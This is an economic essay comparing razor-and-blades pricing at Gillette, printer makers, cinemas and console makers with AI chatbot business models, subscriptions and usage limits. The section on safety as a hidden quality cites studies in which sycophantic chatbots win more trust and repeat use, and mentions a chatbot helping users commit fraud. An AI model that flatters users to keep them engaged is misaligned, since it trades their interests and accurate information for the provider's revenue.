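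Advertising could affect quality as well as time. In the model in *Mechanism Design for Ad-Supported Platforms* (2026), a general rise in advertising profits leads the platform to show its content to more people. The platform then has to leave more of the content's value to the users who like it most, which makes better content less profitable, so the platform invests less in quality.

*An Economic Framework for Generative Engines* applies a similar trade-off to chatbots, but the company chooses how often to show advertisements rather than how addictive to make the product. When a non-subscriber asks a question, the company does best to show an advertisement only if the immediate income exceeds the long-run value of an answer without one. Answers without advertisements keep people using the service and bring them closer to subscribing. In a simulation of 500 users, a company that always showed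 advertisements earned more early on but lost more users and gained subscribers more slowly.

In the advertising model, stronger competition leads to fewer advertisements because an annoyed user can take the question to another chatbot. In Ichihashi and Kim's model, competition is harmful when users' time is scarce, because addictive features keep them from switching to a rival. Which model is more accurate probably depends on how people use the chatbot. They can easily look up a fact elsewhere, but may not want to leave a companion chatbot they are attached to. The main version of the advertising model also assumes that subscribers never leave, so it doesn't cover what a company might do to keep them.

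### What AI contracts reward

How customers pay may affect the answers they get as well as how many questions they ask. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen argue that payment per token can encourage wordy answers, while subscriptions can encourage a company to settle for lower quality to save money. Both incentives follow from the formula for the gain from use if a unit of use is a token. The company earns p − c by adding a token to a metered answer, and it saves c by leaving one out of a subscriber's answer. Economists call the underlying problem moral hazard, which arises when customers cannot see how much effort they are paying for.

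Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen give the example of Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, whose performance on complex engineering tasks got worse. Its creator, Boris Cherny, attributed this to two design changes: the model began to set its own thinking time, and the default effort setting was changed to a middle level. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen treat the episode as preliminary evidence that AI agents and their providers reduce effort to raise profit. It is weak evidence of a profit motive, since the changes also reduced waiting times, and shorter thinking earns Anthropic less from customers who pay by the token.

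Customers can resist wordiness to some extent. *Keep, Customize, or Exit* (Gundogan, Turkmen and Bastopcu, 2026) models a company that sets a price per token and a default amount of reasoning, which is the text an AI generates before it answers. Users can accept the default, choose their own amount or leave. The default affects how much reasoning users get only if they value the convenience of not adjusting it.

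Extra reasoning may also be worth its price. *Who Pays for Thinking?* (2026) compares metered and fixed prices for reasoning that users cannot see. Whether more computation benefits users depends on how much it improves answers, what it costs to run, and how much users lose from errors and delays. A longer answer under metered pricing is therefore not by itself a sign of harm.

A dishonest company could even charge more for the same text, because text can be divided into tokens in different ways. *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of a model that produces "Tangier, Morocco" as four tokens. The company knows how the model divided the words, but the customer has to trust the company's count. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* (2025) shows that charging per token gives companies an incentive to misreport the count, and that charging per character removes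 this incentive. The customer reads the same answer either way, so this would be overcharging rather than overuse.

Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen would rather have customers pay for results. They report an experiment in which a user wants the strongest of three older OpenAI models to do a task but can't see which one did it. Under the best contract, the user paid 3 cents for a long answer without checking it further. The user compared short answers with a reference answer from another model and paid 47 cents for those that did well. The user did 14% better than under the best simpler contract. Even this contract pays something for length, because length is cheap to measure. Checking quality costs more and is prone to error, and it would be harder for a chatbot used for companionship than for one that writes code.

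### Safety as a hidden quality

Users may be no better at judging safety than at judging effort. If a company spent less on testing or monitoring once people had joined, most answers would look the same. Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen raise the related possibility that an AI service could hand a sensitive task, such as summarising medical records, to a cheaper model without the user's knowledge.

Suppose a company saves k per customer each month by cutting safety, customers find out after t months, and the company then restores it. By then a share λ of customers have decided to leave, and each of them would have brought in a future profit of V. The cut pays if

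kt > λV

If k is $1, V is $50 and a fifth of customers leave, the company loses $10 of future profit per customer, so the cut pays only if customers take more than ten months to notice. If high switching costs mean only one customer in twenty leaves, the threshold falls to two and a half months. If customers never notice, the cut always pays unless the company faces other costs, such as lawsuits, regulators' fines or a damaged reputation among new customers.

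Gabaix and Laibson extend their model to customers who learn about hidden prices from experience. The longer these customers keep buying an overpriced extra before they learn, the fewer careless customers a firm needs to make hiding the price worthwhile. Gabaix and Laibson expect any particular hidden fee to fade as people learn about it, but new customers arrive, old ones forget, and firms find new things to hide. Users would be especially slow to learn about a chatbot's rare but serious failures from experience, since most would never encounter one.

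A safer competitor might not gain much by exposing the problem. As in the hotel example, a user who learns that a cheap chatbot gives careless medical advice can take medical questions to a doctor and keep the chatbot for everything else. The competitor has more to gain if users can't easily avoid the danger, as when a chatbot leaks private conversations.

Customers may even like some lapses, such as flattery. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants trusted a sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again, so flattery could increase renewals even under a flat subscription. (In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), however, a sycophantic chatbot made people's behaviour less polarised on average, so flattery doesn't always have the effect one might fear.) Customers also have little reason to leave when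 the harm falls on somebody else, as when a chatbot helps them commit fraud.

A company can make the saving k whether it sells subscriptions, tokens or advertising. Razor-and-blades pricing affects the decision mainly through λ, because a costly entry product makes customers slower to leave. A free chatbot doesn't have this effect.

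## What studies of razors, printers and consoles found

Between November 1904 and November 1921, Gillette's company was in an ideal position to use razor-and-blades pricing. Its patents covered the razor, the thin double-edged blade and the combination of the two, so no other firm could legally sell a blade for a Gillette handle. Picker used advertisements, annual reports and mail-order catalogues to study the company's prices in those years, and found that the razor was expensive.

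### Gillette's prices, 1903 to 1930

In the 1890s, men who shaved at home sharpened their own blades. Montgomery Ward's 1895 mail-order catalogue offered 35 straight razors for 60 cents to $3.50 and one safety razor, the Star, for $1.50. A spare Star blade cost $1, which implies that the handle cost 50 cents, so cheap handles with costly blades were on sale before Gillette sold anything.

Gillette first advertised its razor in October 1903, at $5 with twenty blades. The company would resharpen a used blade for 2.5 cents or sell a new one for 5 cents. A month later it told customers they never needed to sharpen a blade, and the $5 set contained twelve. By mid-1904 it had settled on $5 for the set and $1 for each additional dozen blades, so the handle made up about $4 of the set's price. Five dollars was roughly a third of the average weekly industrial wage, and Gillette threatened to prosecute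 dealers who charged less. Sears sold the set at full price until 1913, when it cut the price to $3.79.

Gillette's rivals sold the cheap razors. In 1906, Ever-Ready and Gem Junior each offered a handle and seven blades for $1, and charged 25 cents to exchange old blades for new ones. But they had no monopoly on their replacement blades. By 1913, Sears stocked blades that fitted both brands and several others, at 49 cents a dozen.

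A 1906 Gillette memorandum described each razor as "paying tribute to the company as long as the user lives". In 1920 the company sold about 2.1 million razor sets and 19.1 million extra packs of blades. At list prices, the extra packs made up nearly two-thirds of the combined value of these sales. Gillette could therefore rely on refills for much of its income without selling the razor at a loss.

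Gillette introduced its cheap razor in 1921, six months before its patents expired. It launched a new patented model at $5 and relaunched the old one as the Brownie at $1. Sears sold the Brownie for 85 cents, slightly less than Ever-Ready and Gem razors, which were 88 cents. Gillette's razor sales doubled that year to 4.2 million sets, and in 1922 it began giving away razors with Wrigley's chewing gum.

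By this time other firms could legally make blades for the old Gillette razor, and by 1929 Sears sold four compatible brands. Gillette's blade sales and profits rose despite this competition and a 20% increase in the list price of each blade in 1924, when it cut a $1 packet from twelve blades to ten. Economic theory suggests that the competition should have made it hard to earn money from blades. Picker cannot tell whether habit, better blades or something else kept customers loyal.

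In 1929 a smaller competitor, Auto Strop, launched the Probak blade, which fitted Gillette razors, while Auto Strop's new handles did not accept Gillette blades. Gillette responded in 1930 with a new razor and blade before it had secured patents on the blade, and Auto Strop sued. By October, Gillette had agreed to buy Auto Strop, whose founder soon became chairman of the combined company's board.

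This history contradicts the textbook story about Gillette, but it is based on prices rather than production costs. Yang (2019), in *Price Discrimination on Complementary Goods*, points out that a $5 razor might have had a low margin if it was expensive to make. That seems unlikely because competitors sold a handle and seven blades for $1, although their razors may have been worse.

### Margins on blades and popcorn

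Yang tried to estimate Gillette's modern margins from US store sales in 2015 and 2016. The data covered 18 razors and cartridges in 75 urban areas over eight quarters, or 10,800 observations. Companies rarely publish what a cartridge costs to make, so Yang inferred the margins from demand. The fewer customers a company would lose by raising its price slightly, the wider its margin must be if it is maximising profit. Yang estimated how buyers responded to prices, then calculated the margin that would make each observed price the most profitable one.

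| Product | Cartridge price | Estimated margin | Disposable razor price | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gillette Mach 3 | $2.58 | $0.77 (30%) | $2.85 | $0.88 (31%) |
| Gillette Fusion | $4.06 | $0.86 (21%) | $5.05 | $1.37 (27%) |
| Schick Quattro | $2.60 | $0.47 (18%) | $2.40 | $0.58 (24%) |
| Schick Hydro 5 | $3.30 | $0.41 (12%) | $2.91 | $0.48 (16%) |

All four brands earned less on a cartridge than on a disposable razor, which needs no refills. For Gillette, the difference in margin explained about 46% of the difference in price. Yang concludes that Gillette, like Oi's amusement park, holds down the price of cartridges so that it can charge more for handles. But Yang left out packs that combine a handle with cartridges and so never estimated the margin on a handle. The figures also depend on the assumption that companies set the most profitable price. Still, the figures suggest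 that blades earn a moderate margin and that Gillette gained 77 or 86 cents for each additional cartridge a customer used.

An earlier study, *Retail Competition and the Dynamics of Demand for Tied Goods* (Hartmann and Nair, 2010), modelled shoppers who plan ahead, stock up on blades and choose between kinds of shop. Shoppers switched readily between kinds of shop when buying a razor, but less readily when buying blades. Warehouse clubs had the most power over blade prices, though many of their customers were heavy users who would have bought the razor anyway. Yang reads the study as showing that demand in this market suits expensive handles and cheap cartridges, but notes that it did not test what manufacturers did. Stocking up also makes it harder to measure use from sales, because a man who buys a year's supply of blades at a discount may not shave any more often.

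Cinemas provide better evidence for metering. Expensive popcorn works as a meter only if the people who buy the most of it would also have paid more for their tickets. Gil and Hartmann tested this in *Empirical Analysis of Metering Price Discrimination* (2009), using ticket and snack sales from a Spanish cinema chain between 2002 and 2006. They compared snack spending in busy and quiet weeks. In quiet weeks, when the films are poor, the people who still come are mostly the keenest filmgoers. Snack sales were proportionately higher in those weeks, as metering requires.

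According to an article on the study from Stanford's business school (Stanford GSB, 2009), snacks account for about 20% of cinemas' gross revenue but 40% of their profits. This is partly because cinemas share ticket revenue with film distributors but keep everything they earn from snacks, which gives them a reason to favour snack sales even without metering. High snack prices may also keep tickets cheaper for filmgoers who care about price. The study compares how much different customers spend but does not measure whether they regretted buying snacks.

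Cinemas therefore seem to shift their profit from tickets to snacks, while Gillette seems to shift its profit from blades to razors. Popular accounts nevertheless treat both as examples of the same model.

### Consoles sold at a loss

Games consoles fit the textbook story better. Liu (2010), in *Dynamics of Pricing in the Video Game Console Market*, studied the competition between Sony's PlayStation and the Nintendo 64 from September 1996. Neither company published its costs, so Liu used analysts' estimates of parts and assembly costs. By these estimates, a PlayStation cost $260 to make when it went on sale in 1995 and $210 a year later, and a Nintendo 64 cost $160. Both consoles sold for about $200 in autumn 1996. If shops kept 20% of that, as Liu assumed, each manufacturer received $160, so Sony lost about $50 on every console and Nintendo broke even.

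Sony later cut its price, but its costs fell faster, so its margin improved. Liu explains the early loss by an indirect network effect, in which more owners attract more game developers and more games attract more owners. In simulations, Nintendo would have overtaken Sony if it had offered 10% more games, or if it had started with a million consoles already in homes, as Sony did. Clements and Ohashi (2004), in *Indirect Network Effects and the Product Cycle*, also found that low introductory prices worked well early in a console's life in the United States, while a wider choice of games mattered more later. A company may therefore accept an early loss to win developers or while it waits for costs to fall, so the loss does not prove that it plans to overcharge for refills.

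Derdenger (2010), in *Technological Tying and the Intensity of Competition*, directly examined the link between hardware prices and game sales in the next generation of consoles. The study used 35 months of US sales data on the PlayStation 2, Xbox and GameCube and roughly 1,200 games. A console maker earns a royalty on each copy of a game that an outside developer sells, and the full profit on games it makes itself. If its own games run only on its console, it has a reason to charge more for the console, because the games make it more attractive, but also a reason to charge less, because each extra console sells more games. In Derdenger's simulations the second effect was stronger, and exclusive games made console makers compete harder on price. The model holds the quality and supply of other games fixed, so it captures only part of the effect.

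Console makers earn money when people buy games, not when they play them. A player who spends a thousand hours on one game may bring in less revenue than one who tries ten games and finishes none. Razor-and-blades pricing thus rewards the seller for each refill sold, and it would reward engagement directly only if the company sold refills by the hour or by the message.

Atari's experience shows why console makers now control who can publish games. The company sold its 2600 console at about cost and relied on games for its profit. Several of its programmers then left to found Activision, which made cheaper games of similar quality for the same console, and Atari failed to stop them in court. Atari lost profit and also control over the quality of games for its console. Derdenger attributes the industry's collapse in the early 1980s partly to too many developers releasing poor games. Atari designed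 its later consoles to accept only licensed games.

### How printer makers protect their ink

Printer makers face competition like Activision's from firms that refill old cartridges or make compatible ones. Their main technical defence is a chip on the cartridge, which the printer checks before printing. Manufacturers can also change which cartridges a printer accepts after it is sold, by updating its firmware (built-in software). In September 2016, for example, many HP printers stopped accepting other firms' cartridges that had previously worked. HP later released an update that reversed the change.

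A manufacturer can also try to use the law. The printer maker Lexmark sold some toner cartridges at full price and others at a discount of about 20% to customers who agreed to use them once and return the empties only to Lexmark. A chip prevented anyone from refilling the discounted ones. When the company Static Control made chips that imitated Lexmark's, Lexmark sued under a US law against breaking digital locks. In 2004 a federal appeals court lifted the order that had stopped Static Control from selling them. A year later, another appeals court accepted that the terms printed on a cartridge's box could bind the buyer as a contract.

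The main dispute was about patents. A small firm, Impression Products, bought used Lexmark cartridges that other companies had refilled and fitted with new chips, and resold them. Lexmark argued that this infringed its patents because the original buyers had agreed not to reuse the cartridges. In *Impression Products v. Lexmark* (2017), the US Supreme Court ruled that a company gives up its patent rights over an item when it sells that item, at home or abroad, whatever conditions it attaches to the sale. Lexmark might still sue a customer for breaking a contract, but it could not use patent law against a firm that refilled the customer's empty cartridges.

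The ruling left printer makers with plenty of protection. They can still use patents against firms that build copies of their cartridges from scratch, and the ruling doesn't require printers to accept refilled cartridges. It did make chips and firmware more important, since these work without a lawsuit.

Selling ink by subscription changes how printing affects the company's profit. HP's Instant Ink customers pay a monthly fee for a number of pages, however much ink each page uses, and HP sends new cartridges before the old ones run out. Suppose a plan costs $5 for 100 pages and the ink for an average page costs HP 2 cents. HP keeps $5 from a subscriber who prints nothing and $3 from one who prints all 100 pages. If further pages cost the subscriber 10 cents each, HP earns 8 cents on each one. Printing therefore reduces HP's profit up to the limit and increases it beyond that, as use does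 for an AI company that sells a flat subscription and paid credits.

The subscription also reverses the incentive to waste ink. A company that sells cartridges gains when its printers use ink faster, but one that charges by the page pays for the ink, so it gains when they use less. Customers are still locked in, perhaps more tightly, because HP disables the subscription cartridges when they cancel.

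### Cheaper blades

Gillette lost much of its hold on the razor market after 2010. It had raised cartridge prices as it moved from two blades to three and then five. By 2012 its customers paid an average of $18.04 for a pack of refills, against $15.32 across the industry, according to *How long does a razor really last?* (Cendrowski, 2012). Schick's customers paid nearly $8 less than Gillette's, and Dollar Shave Club, a mail-order start-up, offered blades from $1 a month.

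Gillette's owner, Procter & Gamble, had 71% of the North American razor and blade market when Dollar Shave Club launched and 59% five years later. Wahba (2017), in *Procter & Gamble Is Shaving the Price of Its Gillette Razors*, reports that the company responded by cutting some prices by as much as 20% from March 2017 and leaving others unchanged. The cuts closed little of the price gap with Dollar Shave Club. The South African news site IOL gives prices of $2 to $6 for a Gillette cartridge, $2 to $2.75 for Schick's and 20 cents for Dollar Shave Club's cheapest. A 20% cut would bring a $2 cartridge down to $1.60.

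Most of this competition came from companies with their own handles. A Gillette customer who joined Dollar Shave Club had to replace the handle too, but a handle costs so little that this hardly mattered. Gillette also faced a direct substitute for its refills after its Mach 3 patent expired, when Schick's owner, Edgewell, began selling a cartridge that fitted Mach 3 handles.

Dollar Shave Club was only one cause. Gillette's share of US refill sales had fallen three percentage points between 2010 and early 2012, before the start-up was well known, and many shoppers had switched to cheaper brands of all kinds during the recession. Still, a market leader with famous products could not keep both its prices and its customers once cheaper refills were easy to buy. High margins on recurring fees, the second link in the claim about AI, would face the same pressure from cheaper models.

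### Using refills up faster

A seller can sell more blades by getting customers to replace each one sooner, even if they don't shave more. For many years Gillette would not say how long a cartridge lasted. Cendrowski argues that this suited the company, because customers who did not know might throw blades away too early. About 10% of men replaced their blades on a fixed schedule, and the rest went by feel.

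By Yang's estimates for the Fusion, a man who changes his cartridge every week spends $211 a year and earns Gillette a margin of about $45. If he changes it every five weeks, he spends $42 and Gillette's margin is about $9. If the older blade shaves just as well, changing it weekly costs him an extra $169 a year. Gillette gains about $36 of that, and the rest goes on making and selling cartridges he did not need.

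In 2012, as its market share fell, Gillette advertised that a ProGlide cartridge could last up to five weeks. A company spokesman said the aim was to change how customers saw the brand's value. Competition therefore led Gillette to disclose information it had withheld when it was dominant. This outcome is more hopeful than the one in Gabaix and Laibson's model, where no hotel gains by explaining its hidden charges. Gillette gained because a longer-lasting blade made its high price look more reasonable.

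The episode is suggestive, but no one measured how many blades men threw away too soon, and Gillette's silence doesn't prove that it intended them to. Faster replacement isn't always wasteful. When Gillette told men in 1903 to stop sharpening their blades, it sold more blades, but it also spared its customers a chore that most did badly.

Printer makers have faced more direct accusations. In 2006, Epson settled an American class action by owners who alleged that its printers reported cartridges as empty when they still held usable ink. Epson denied wrongdoing and said the remaining ink protected the print head. Because the case was settled, no court decided whether Epson had designed the warning to sell more ink. Lexmark's single-use chips are a clearer case of deliberate waste, since they made customers replace cartridges that could have been refilled. However, those customers had accepted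 the restriction in return for a discount.

None of the pricing studies of razors, cinemas or consoles documents a seller inducing wasteful use, and their methods would be unlikely to detect it. Yang, Liu and Derdenger all infer how much people value a product from what they buy at different prices, so a man who throws away a good blade every week appears in the data as someone who values blades highly. To find out whether he is wasting money, a researcher would have to tell him how long the blade lasts and see whether he changes his habits, or have him try an old blade and a new one without knowing which is which.

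## What subscription prices and usage limits show

An AI company counts every token its subscribers use and stops them at a limit, whereas Gillette could not see how long a man kept a blade. These limits let outsiders measure the most use a flat fee can buy. In June 2026 SemiAnalysis, a research firm that studies chips and AI computing, bought every Anthropic and OpenAI subscription tier and ran long coding tasks on each until it reached the weekly limit. It then calculated what the same tokens would have cost through the API. The monthly total was up to $14,000 for a $200 ChatGPT plan and up to $8,000 for a $200 Claude plan.

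The $14,000 in TechSpot's *A $200 ChatGPT subscription could cost OpenAI $14,000* (2026) is what a customer would have paid for the same tokens without a subscription. The article presents it as OpenAI's cost, but serving those tokens costs OpenAI less.

### From list prices to losses

Let F be the monthly fee, V the API price of a fully used allowance, and u the subscriber's utilisation. If serving a token costs the company a fraction k of its API price, the company's profit from the subscriber is

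F − kuV

and it breaks even when u = F ÷ (kV). According to TechSpot, SemiAnalysis put the break-even point for the $200 plans at about 10% utilisation for Claude and 5.7% for ChatGPT. Ten per cent of $8,000 is $800, and so, near enough, is 5.7% of $14,000. A $200 fee covers $800 of tokens only if they cost a quarter of their API price to serve.

The cheaper plans give the same fraction because SemiAnalysis assumed it. Cuofano (2026) reports that the firm assumed a 75% margin on the API. The break-even rates therefore depend on an assumption about cost as well as on the measured allowances. The table takes the allowances from CodeSOTA's *The subscription giveaway proves the token margin* (2026) and shows how much the assumption affects the break-even rates.

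| Plan in June 2026 | Monthly fee | Full allowance at API prices | Break-even utilisation if k = 25% | Break-even utilisation if k = 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Pro | $20 | $400 | 20% | 50% |
| Claude Max 5x | $100 | $2,000 | 20% | 50% |
| Claude Max 20x | $200 | $8,000 | 10% | 25% |
| ChatGPT Plus | $20 | $700 | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| ChatGPT Pro 5x | $100 | $3,500 | 11.4% | 28.6% |
| ChatGPT Pro 20x | $200 | $14,000 | 5.7% | 14.3% |

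A quarter may be too high for k. CodeSOTA, a site that tracks AI models and their prices, used operating figures that the Chinese developer DeepSeek published for its own servers to estimate what a larger Western model might cost to run. It simulated 100,000 random combinations of model size, chip cost and efficiency, and the median cost was $2.41 per million output tokens. Anthropic was charging $25 for that many tokens from its Opus models, so k would be about a tenth. For OpenAI, k depends on the model. It is roughly a quarter at the price of about $10 that CodeSOTA uses in one place for OpenAI's flagship tier, and less than a tenth at the $30 it lists elsewhere for GPT-5.5.

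If k is a quarter, a subscriber who uses all of the $14,000 allowance costs OpenAI $3,500, a loss of $3,300 after the subscription fee. If k is a tenth, the loss is $1,200. Either way, OpenAI is selling to that subscriber below cost, though the loss is much less than $14,000.

CodeSOTA also argues that no business would give subscribers usage worth 70 times what they pay unless the API list price were almost all margin. If a company just broke even on a subscriber who used the full allowance, serving would cost 200 ÷ 14,000, or 1.4%, of the API price. But there is no evidence that AI companies break even on such subscribers, and CodeSOTA concedes that they may lose money on their heaviest users, as gyms do on members who come every day.

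The list price could be the right measure of cost when computing is scarce. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, points out that every subsidised token is then one the company cannot sell at API prices. If API customers are waiting for capacity, a subscriber who uses $800 of tokens would cost the company $800 in lost sales, however little the chips cost to run. If nobody is waiting, the chips would otherwise be idle, so the company would lose only the cost of serving the subscriber.

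A plan's dollar value can also change when the plan itself doesn't. When OpenAI cut the API price of its GPT-6.1 Sol model, the dollar value of using Sol through a subscription fell, although subscribers could still use as many tokens as before. SemiAnalysis changed its approach in the autumn. In *Anthropic Subscriptions Offer 5x+ More Value Than OpenAI*, Megalaa, Kan and Patel (2026) treat a plan as a monthly stock of credits, which each model and each type of token uses up at its own rate. They estimate these rates by sending prompts that use mostly one type of token and checking how far the company's usage meter moves. They conclude that a plan's dollar value depends on the model and the work it is used for.

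Parekh reports that, by this method, $200 a month bought about $2,897 worth of GPT-6 Astra usage from OpenAI in October. The same fee bought about $2,485 worth of Claude Fable 5.1, which Anthropic caps at half of the plan's allowance. For the two companies' everyday models, Claude plans gave about five times as much usage as ChatGPT plans. These numbers are far below June's, but both the models and the limits had changed, so the drop does not measure how much either company tightened its plans.

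### Whether subscriptions lose money as a group

Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publishes how much of their allowance subscribers use, so outsiders have to infer whether light users offset the cost of serving heavy ones.

CodeSOTA tried to estimate average utilisation from reports that the two companies' overall gross margins in 2025 were between 33% and 40%. It assumed that the API brought in 40% of revenue at a 92% margin and that every subscriber had the $200 Claude plan. This gives an average utilisation of between 20% and 35%, and the plan breaks even at about 31%. By this estimate, subscriptions earn little or lose money. However, the calculation leaves out free users, so it attributes the cost of serving them to subscribers.

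According to numbers that Megalaa and colleagues call rough, subscriptions bring in 10% of Anthropic's revenue but can take up over 40% of its inference computing. If the other 60% of computing brings in the other 90% of revenue, a chip serving subscribers earns a sixth of what it would earn serving other customers.

That is a poor return, but not necessarily a loss. Kahn reported that Anthropic's prospectus listed revenue of $16.28 billion for the first half of 2026 and spending of $2.4 billion on serving tokens to customers. Subscribers' 10% share of the revenue is $1.63 billion, and their 40% share of the spending is $0.96 billion. On these figures, subscribers paid about $1.70 for every dollar it cost to serve them, and Anthropic would have lost money on them as a group only if they had used more than 68% of the computing.

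This calculation combines an autumn estimate with spring accounts, and "over 40%" could mean much more than 40%. It also leaves out the costs of research and training new models. Still, it suggests that Anthropic's paid plans, taken together, were not sold at a loss, as razors are in the razor-and-blades model. OpenAI may be different, because its plans in June allowed more usage than Anthropic's for the same fees, and Megalaa and colleagues note that subscriptions make up a larger share of its revenue.

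### What a free user costs

A free tier loses money on every user unless advertising covers the cost, though the loss per person may be tiny. Suppose the model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 500 for each message. At CodeSOTA's median costs of 14 cents per million tokens read and $2.41 per million written, each answer costs about 0.15 cents. Someone who sends ten messages a day would cost the company about 45 cents a month.

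A billion such people would cost it more than $5 billion a year. *'A new renaissance of creativity'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that ChatGPT has 1.2 billion weekly users, paying and free. For comparison, CodeSOTA cites an estimate by the news site The Information that OpenAI spent about $8.4 billion on inference in 2025. The example gives only a sense of scale, because the message lengths are invented and a company can put free users on a smaller, cheaper model.

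A subscriber who pays $20 a month and costs $5 to serve leaves $15, enough to serve 33 of these free users, so subscriptions would cover the free tier's serving costs if one user in 34 subscribed. The first link in the claim about AI is a loss on the entry product. The free tier fits that better than any paid plan does, but the company recovers the money from a minority of users.

### Why the heaviest subscriber is the least profitable

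The printer maker in the first example gains $20 from each extra cartridge. By contrast, if serving costs a quarter of the API price, each extra percentage point of the allowance used on the $200 Claude plan, as it stood in June, costs Anthropic $20. After serving costs, the company keeps $100 a month from a subscriber who uses 5% of the allowance and loses $800 a month on one who uses 50%.

Flat plans also attract the people who cost the most to serve. Anyone whose tokens would cost more than $200 a month through the API saves money by subscribing, and $200 is only 2.5% of the $8,000 allowance. Subscribers who use between 2.5% and 10% of the allowance pay less than the API price, and Anthropic still covers its cost. Above 10%, Anthropic loses money, and heavier use increases both its loss and the subscriber's saving.

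A few such people can cancel out the profit on many others. For example, if 90 of 100 subscribers to this plan use 4% of the allowance and ten use 80%, the 90 light users bring in a profit of $120 each, or $10,800 a month. The ten heavy users cost the company $1,400 each, or $14,000, so the plan loses $3,200. If the company halves the allowance, the light users are unaffected, but the heavy users hit the new limit. The loss on each heavy user falls to $800, and the plan makes a profit of $2,800.

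Actual heavy users may be less extreme. PYMNTS's *The AI Price War Is Great News for Consumers* (2026) cites an estimate by the company Finout that power users on the $200 Claude plan can consume $600 to $1,500 of computing at API prices. If k is a quarter, these users cost Anthropic $150 to $375 a month, so some would be profitable and others not. If k is a tenth, all would be profitable.

SemiAnalysis tested the plans with coding agents, which work through long tasks on their own. TechSpot reports that such systems can need up to 1,000 times as many tokens as a standard prompt. Conversation is much cheaper. A user who sent 200 messages a day, each the size of those in the free-tier example, would cost about $9 a month and still be profitable on a $20 plan, though long conversations would cost more because the model has to reprocess earlier messages. A flat fee therefore gives a company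 a strong reason to limit heavy coding but only a weak one to discourage hours of chat, which may also help renewals.

### Limits, model choice and smaller allowances

Unlike a printer maker selling ink, an AI company selling flat-price plans has a reason to ration use. Weekly limits cap how much any subscriber can cost the company. A shorter limit, such as one that resets every five hours, makes the weekly allowance harder to use up, because subscribers can't carry over what they leave unused while asleep or in a meeting.

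Competition has weakened this second restraint. In September, OpenAI promised not to bring back the five-hour limit on its $200 plan. At the end of October, Anthropic renamed its $100 plan Max and its $200 plan Ultra, and dropped the five-hour cap for verified Ultra accounts, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Drops Five-Hour Cap for Verified Ultra Subscribers* (2026). Anthropic did not change the weekly allowances or the fees. If Ultra subscribers now use more of their weekly allowances, Anthropic spends more to serve them for the same $200.

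Companies also steer subscribers towards models that cost less to run. Anthropic gives slightly less value per dollar on Opus 5.5 than on its smaller Sonnet 5.5, and much less on Fable 5.1. Parekh writes that when Fable 5 launched, subscribers had access for only two weeks before they had to pay for it separately. Earlier, in April, Anthropic stopped heavy users of other companies' agents from running them on its flat-rate plans.

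OpenAI applies a similar rule to speed. According to its *About ChatGPT Pro tiers*, Fast mode uses up the allowance at 2.5 times the standard rate, and Ultrafast mode at eight times the standard rate. Only the $500 plan includes Ultrafast. A subscriber who reaches one model's limit can switch to another model instead of waiting or buying credits.

### Cuts that companies took back

On 29 September 2026 OpenAI announced that it would halve the coding and office-work allowance on its $200 plan without changing the price. Existing subscribers would keep the old allowance for another month. OpenAI introduced a $500 plan the same day, which by SemiAnalysis's count offered only about 21% more use of GPT-6 Astra than the $200 plan had before the cut.

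OpenAI's help page at the time said the lower allowance was "to reflect our increasingly efficient models". This explanation has some merit. If a new model does the same job with half the tokens, a subscriber with half the allowance can finish as many jobs as before, but the company then gets the whole benefit of the better model.

On 29 October, after subscribers complained, OpenAI dropped its plan to reduce ChatGPT usage limits. McNeal (2026), in *OpenAI caves to backlash and reverses course on reducing ChatGPT usage limits*, quotes Thibault Sottiaux, an OpenAI product executive, telling subscribers, "We heard your kind feedback". OpenAI also doubled the allowances on the $100 and $500 plans but left the $20 Plus plan unchanged. Giving more to the subscribers who can cost the company the most makes little sense if each plan has to cover its own costs each month, but it makes more sense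 if those subscribers influence what others buy.

Anthropic's retreat was slower and only partial. In May it temporarily raised weekly limits in Claude Code, its coding agent, by 50%, and it repeatedly moved the end date. In a statement of 29 August, which Reece (2026) quotes in full, it promised a permanent 25% rise on the standard limits from 14 September and added that this meant 17% less than subscribers were getting at the time. Both figures are correct. If the standard limit is 100, the temporary one was 150 and the new one is 125, which is 17% below 150. In *The Raise That Is a Cut*, paddo (2026) argues that a promotion that lasts four months and has four end dates has become the product.

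OpenAI's allowances shrank again in November, this time because it corrected an error. The News International's *OpenAI offers one-time usage reset after GPT-6.2 billing error* (2026) reports that the company had undercounted use of its new GPT-6.2 models in their launch week. After the correction, subscribers would reach their limits 40% faster on Astra and 25% faster on Sol. If Astra use now counts at 1.4 times the earlier rate, an allowance that lasted seven days now lasts five. OpenAI did not charge for the uncounted use and offered a free usage reset.

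OpenAI also merged the separate allowances for ChatGPT and Codex into one. TechRadar's *‘I’m already down 25% in seven minutes!’* describes a subscriber who used a quarter of a five-hour allowance in seven minutes, and others who wanted to know how OpenAI calculates usage. The company publishes its fees and the rates at which some modes use up the allowance, but not how many tokens each plan includes. Megalaa and colleagues note that AI companies can change a plan without announcing it by altering how many credits a model uses.

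### Whether prices will rise once people depend on AI

The comparison with Uber implies that AI companies will charge more once people cannot easily do without the product. The theory of switching costs partly supports this prediction. Heavy users would have the most to lose, because they now get what *'The math doesn't work'* (Caswell, 2026) describes as an enormous discount on computing.

A company can charge more without changing the monthly fee by cutting the usage allowance. If it halves the allowance, subscribers who use all of it pay twice as much per token, but most subscribers never reach the limit and so have no reason to object. The cuts Anthropic announced in August and OpenAI announced in September fit the prediction in that respect.

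But subscription fees were falling in mid-2026. Google cut its top plan from $250 to $200 a month in May and its cheapest paid plan from $7.99 to $4.99 in June. PYMNTS cites a Reuters report that OpenAI was also considering large cuts because it expected Anthropic to do the same. Meta began to test its first paid AI plans, at $7.99 to $19.99. PYMNTS attributes the price war to slower subscription growth and more careful spending by businesses.

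OpenAI had already competed on usage allowances when it added a $100 plan, matching Anthropic's price. Engadget's *OpenAI has a new $100 ChatGPT Pro plan* quotes an OpenAI spokesperson claiming that Codex gives "more coding capacity per dollar" than Claude Code. Megalaa and colleagues think the subsidy is meant to acquire customers. They credit OpenAI's generous usage-limit resets with part of a surge in Codex use, and say the resets forced Anthropic to soften its planned cuts. A programmer who likes a cheap plan may also persuade an employer to buy metered access. The subscription then works as advertising, with the employer paying for the blades. No one has published figures on how often that happens.

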